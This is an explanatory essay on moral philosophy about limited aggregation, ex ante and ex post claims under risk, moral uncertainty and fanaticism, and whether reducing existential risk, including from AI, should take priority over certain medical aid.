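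He is more worried about groups whose members have different amounts at stake. Suppose, with invented weights, that a death counts for 95, a severe impairment for 10 and a mild one for 1.1, and that mild impairments are irrelevant to a death but relevant to severe impairments. Ten people facing severe impairment then outweigh one person facing death, by 100 to 95. If ten people facing mild impairment are added to each side, the ten on the dying person's side count, because they compete only with impairments, and that side rises to 106. The other ten compete with a death, so they don't count and their side stays at 100. Adding equal groups to both sides has reversed the decision. We could avoid this by comparing every claim with the strongest one on either side, but Tomlin argues that this has counterintuitive results too.

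Lohmar's test compares one benefit with one other and gives no guidance on mixed groups, which real charities nearly always help. The philosopher Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation has unacceptable implications when we face risks and make several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the conflict arises even without risk, and blames certain principles about choosing over time. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* accepts that two groups that each lose may win when combined, but denies that this is devastating. If the critics are right and we should always aggregate, Lohmar's conclusion about animals still stands, but enough headaches would also outweigh a human life.

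## Does existential risk still come first if aggregation is limited and moral theory uncertain?

If no number of headaches can outweigh a life, perhaps no number of tiny chances of a life can either. In the invented example, the risk grant improves each future person's chances by only one in 100 million, and it beats the medical grant because we add up those chances across 10^14 people. Lohmar's thesis summary for the Heinrich Böll Foundation lists aggregation and moral uncertainty among its keywords, and either could change which grant is the better choice.

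### Tiny chances for a great many people

Curran imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would lower the chance that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country from ten in ten million to five in ten million, saving 50 lives in expectation. Curran argues that Arthur should treat the patients if we doubt that weak claims can add up to outweigh strong ones.

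Curran assesses the claims in two ways. The first is *ex ante*, which looks at how much each particular person's prospects improve before the risk resolves. Each patient gains nearly a whole life, while each citizen gains a one-in-two-million chance of keeping theirs. To see whether such small claims count, she asks whether someone could refuse to take an equally small risk to save another person's life. Harry sees a child choking across a road, and crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him. Most of us think he must cross. Curran infers that a tiny risk of death is irrelevant when weighed against a large one.

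*Ex post*, we look at who would be harmed in each possible outcome. If every citizen's risk were independent, about 50 more people would die without the research, and Arthur could justify choosing it by pointing to them. But an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone or nobody, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die. Arthur can be almost certain that treating the patients will lead to no deaths. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million possible deaths by its improbability, and the claims are again too weak to count.

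In the grant example, each future person gains a fiftieth of what Arthur's citizens gain, so on Curran's argument the foundation should fund the medical grant. The same would hold if the future held 10^40 people instead of 10^14. She assumes for the sake of argument that future people have the same kind of claims as we do, so her conclusion doesn't rely on doubts about the claims of people who may never exist.

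One could resist this by comparing the harms first, death against death, and discounting for probability afterwards. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant. The path would save many travellers time but create a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the islander. If we compare the harms first, the travellers' convenience never counts against a death, so we could never allow the flights.

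Her argument depends on our being able to change a risk only slightly, so it applies even if the risk is high. In *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, Marina Moreno asks what follows if we reject aggregation altogether, and considers how likely our interventions are to make a difference. For unaligned AI, that probability might be fairly large. Suppose such AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone alive, and an international programme would halve that chance. Each person's chance of survival would rise by one in 20, and Harry could surely refuse to take a one-in-20 risk of death for a stranger. Our claims to the programme would then pass Curran's test.

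Now suppose a million donors pay for the programme in equal shares. Each donor lowers the risk by only one in 20 million, so each should apparently fund medicine instead, even though together they should fund the programme. It's awkward for the ex ante view if the answer depends on how we divide the spending.

### Known and unknown victims

Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* starts from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if we can't justify it to each person it affects, and reaches a conclusion like Curran's. The post argues that contractualists should prefer charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides bednets, to work on existential risk. This argument relies on the ex ante view.

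A commenter named Jakob, very probably Lohmar, objected in 2023 that the ex ante view is "clearly wrong". He imagines two missiles, only one of which we can shoot down. One will kill Bob, who is alone in a field. The other will kill 1,000 people in large cities, but nobody knows which 1,000. Each city dweller has only a small chance of being killed, so the ex ante view implies that we should save Bob. It implies this even if the second missile would kill a billion people, provided the population is large enough.

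He also doubts that the view supports bednets. Among a very large group of recipients, each person is unlikely to be the one a net saves. A donor might then do better to help needy people in a small community, even if they benefit a hundred times less. The post's author replied that every moral theory has terrible problems and that this problem isn't a reason to give the view no weight. Jakob thought the problem was as close to a knock-down argument against the view as ethics gets.

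He added that more plausible ways of limiting aggregation under risk are "well compatible" with reducing existential risk. He suggested that a small chance of a much better life seems to ground a more significant claim than the pleasure of watching part of a football match. If Lohmar wrote the comment, it is the closest he has come to publishing a view on the subject. He claimed only that limited aggregation needn't rule out work on existential risk, which is weaker than claiming that such work should come first.

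Lohmar mentioned an unpublished paper by Tomi Francis with similar results. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (2024), Francis thanks Lohmar for comments and defends a similar position. In the main example, we can save either 100 Texans from certain death or eight million New Yorkers from a one-in-10,000 chance that all of them will die. Francis thinks we should save the New Yorkers, which would save 800 lives in expectation.

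Francis rejects the ex ante view for much the same reason as Lohmar, and uses a lottery case to argue against the ex post view. Ninety-nine million people each hold one of 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the drawn ticket dies. We can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. On the ex post view, the fingers don't count because the lottery will almost certainly kill somebody. But if only Bill held a ticket, the fingers would surely count against his one-in-100-million risk, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital even though driving slightly endangers pedestrians.

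Bill's own risk is the same in both lotteries. If the fingers count in only one of them, the reason must be the number of other people who hold tickets, but limited aggregation was supposed to compare people one at a time. Francis argues that to avoid both problems, we must let small risks of death count against certain death. But then the fingers count in the large lottery too, and enough of them would outweigh a 99 percent chance that somebody dies.

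Bastian Steuwer does not draw this lesson. He argues that limited aggregation based on ex post claims leads to a dilemma, which he takes to strengthen the case for the ex ante view. Francis reports that Steuwer also seems willing to defend saving one known person over many unknown ones, at least when the chances are objective and don't just reflect our ignorance.

If Francis is right, the foundation can add up tiny chances again, but the risk grant still loses if we count only people alive today. For it to win, people who would otherwise never exist must have claims too. Francis's example doesn't show that they do, because the New Yorkers in it already exist.

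### High stakes and duty

Suppose the risk grant's expected outcome is a thousand times better. Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that we then ought to choose it. Their stakes argument relies on the principle that we ought to pick one of the best options when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious constraint (such as a ban on killing) forbids it, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. So if the best options for the far future are vastly better than the rest, and the other two conditions hold, we ought to choose one of them.

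Mogensen rejects this principle in *Staking Our Future*. He uses a well-known case in which Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. If the viewers' enjoyment adds up, then with enough viewers it would be better to leave Jones trapped, by as wide a margin as we like. Yet many people think we ought to free him however many are watching. The objection would succeed even if we were only *permitted* to free him.

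The case counts against the risk grant only if a tiny chance of a life is as trivial as a few minutes of football. Mogensen quotes Greaves and MacAskill as accepting that typical longtermist projects give each of a huge number of possible people a very small chance of a significant benefit. Curran would ignore such chances when someone else faces certain death, but Francis would not. The dispute about duty therefore depends largely on the dispute about risk, although Mogensen has a separate argument from the nonidentity problem.

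Richard Chappell's *In defense of stakes sensitivity* (2025) defends the principle against the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who holds that our duty to help others is limited in principle. Chappell imagines two buttons, of which only the one pressed first will work. One sends a robot lifeguard to a drowning person, and the other supports the arts. Some people may think it is permissible to choose the arts. But if the lifeguard button would instead prevent a genocide, choosing the arts would be indecent. Chappell adds that good people want to know what is most worth doing, not only what duty requires.

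Lohmar made his complaint about narrow readings of "deontic" in reply to this post, but in the same comment he called Mogensen's objection a good one. The objection is that benefits may add up fully when we assess outcomes and still not add up when we assess reasons for action. The reason for an act with superb consequences might then be too weak to outweigh a constraint.

Chappell replied that if we should *prefer* the outcome with the greater total good, it is hard to see why we shouldn't also bring it about. Lohmar suggested that how worthwhile an act is may not depend only on how preferable its outcome is, though he admitted that this is a "weird view to have". Chappell objected that you would then have to do something while hoping to fail. In the television case, you would reach for the switch to free Jones and hope that it jams. Lohmar conceded that this was strange and said he would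 need to think more about it.

### Weighing theories by credence

A foundation that can't settle these disputes still has to choose a grant. The best-known rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, we multiply how strongly each moral theory supports it by our credence in that theory (how likely we think it is to be true) and add up the results. We then choose the option with the highest total.

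Suppose the foundation gives 10 percent credence to full aggregation over everyone, including future people, and 90 percent to a view that counts only people alive now:

- On full aggregation, the risk grant saves about a million lives and the medical grant 1,000, so the risk grant is ahead by 999,000. Multiplied by 0.1, this is about 100,000.
- If only present lives count, the medical grant is ahead by 1,000 to 80, or 920 lives. Multiplied by 0.9, this is about 830.

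The risk grant wins by about 100,000 to 830, although the foundation is 90 percent sure that this grant is the worse choice. It would still win if the foundation's credence in full aggregation were only 0.1 percent.

The calculation assumes that a life is worth the same amount on both theories. Although both count lives, a theory on which we owe special concern to living people might give each of them far more weight. If a life counted about 120 times as much on the second theory, the two sides would be roughly equal. Neither theory determines how the value of a life on one compares with its value on the other. Limited aggregation makes the problem worse, because it may imply that we should save the patients without implying *how much* worse the alternatives would be.

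We could instead rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst option is equally large on each. With two grants to choose between, the foundation then always follows the more credible theory, so it funds medicine. But this ignores that far more is at stake on one theory than on the other.

Many people also find the original calculation fanatical, meaning that a remote possibility decides everything if its value would be large enough. With Bostrom's future of about 10^40 people, the risk grant would be worth 10^32 lives on full aggregation, and a credence of about 10^-29 in full aggregation would be enough for the grant to win. Nobody could reasonably be so sure that full aggregation is false as to give it a lower credence than that. Rethink Priorities concludes more modestly that, under moral uncertainty, if we give any weight to views like contractualism, it probably isn't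 right to spend *everything* on existential risk. But maximising expected choiceworthiness could still recommend doing so.

A rival rule is to act on whichever theory we find most credible. The foundation would then fund medicine, and no theory with a tiny credence could determine the choice. But the rule depends on how we count theories, much as Rethink Priorities' figures depended on how it counted causes. If we divide the view that only present lives count into ten versions with 9 percent credence each, full aggregation becomes the most credible theory at 10 percent, and the foundation would fund the risk grant instead.

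Refusing to follow small probabilities also has consequences that are hard to accept, as the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defence of Fanaticism*, which Curran cites. A 99 percent chance of saving a million lives seems better than saving 1,000 for certain, and a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more seems better still. Enough of these steps lead to a minute chance of an astronomical benefit. To avoid preferring that chance to the 1,000 lives, we must either reject a step somewhere, however many more lives it might save, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

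This is a strong argument about which prospects are *better*. Defenders of limited aggregation can reply, as they did to the spectrum objection, that what we ought to choose need not be transitive. Still, the argument makes it hard to reject longtermism as a claim about value simply because the probabilities are small.

### How long would the future last?

The million lives in the grant example also depend on later risks, since the 10^14 future people will exist only if humanity survives later centuries too. Curran notes that the philosopher David Thorstad has argued that reducing existential risk is worth far less than longtermists might claim, and Thorstad's simplest model shows why.

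Let *r* be the risk of extinction in each century and *v* the value of each century we survive. If we get through this century, the expected value of everything from its start onwards is *v*/*r*, or ten centuries' worth of value if the risk is 10 percent per century. If we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, our chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Even if we removed all of this century's risk (*f* = 1), we would gain only the value of one century, because the risk returns in the next.

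If each century is better than the last, the gain is larger. Suppose value grows linearly, so that the second century is worth 2*v*, the third 3*v*, and so on. The future after surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r*², and the gain is *fv*/*r*. At 10 percent risk per century, that is ten times as much as before, and at 1 percent it is a hundred times as much. The more dangerous we think every century is, the less we should value cutting this century's risk by a given fraction, so stressing how high the risk is may weaken the case for reducing it.

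The standard reply is that the risk may be high now and low later. AI is the obvious example, if we face a dangerous period while learning to build advanced systems safely and a much calmer one afterwards. Assume that 10 billion people live in each century. The risk grant lowers this century's extinction risk by one in 100 million, as before, and its value depends on the risk in later centuries:

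| Risk in each later century | Expected people if we survive this century | Expected lives from the risk grant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^11 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10^12 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 10^14 | 1,000,000 |

If the risk stays at 10 percent, the two grants tie. The original million requires the risk to fall to one in 10,000 per century and stay there for a very long time. That could happen if, for instance, safe AI helps us control other dangers, or people settle so widely that no single disaster can reach them all. But new technologies could also bring new risks, and surviving one doesn't make us safe from the next. Anyone who relies on the million needs to show not only that AI is dangerous now, but also that there is reason to expect such a lasting fall in risk.

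### Counting only people alive today

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *Essays on Longtermism* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they give future generations no special weight. They say ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies this spending because a catastrophe would kill so many people already alive. They also think longtermists should promote this policy in politics, since voters could accept it and it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one.

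Suppose a country has 300 million people and its government will pay up to $10 million to save one life in expectation (the numbers are invented but realistic). A programme that lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in 10,000 saves 30,000 lives in expectation, so it is worth up to $300 billion. This figure counts only people alive now, so it doesn't depend on there being 10^14 future people or on whether people who never exist have claims.

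The programme may also appeal to people who reject aggregation. It costs each citizen $1,000 and lowers their own risk of death by one in 10,000. If every citizen would willingly make that trade, the government can justify the programme to each of them separately, without adding up their claims. This works because the same people pay and benefit. If the same $300 billion could instead save patients who will otherwise certainly die, Curran's problem applies again, and cost-benefit analysis will also favour the patients if there are more than 30,000 of them.
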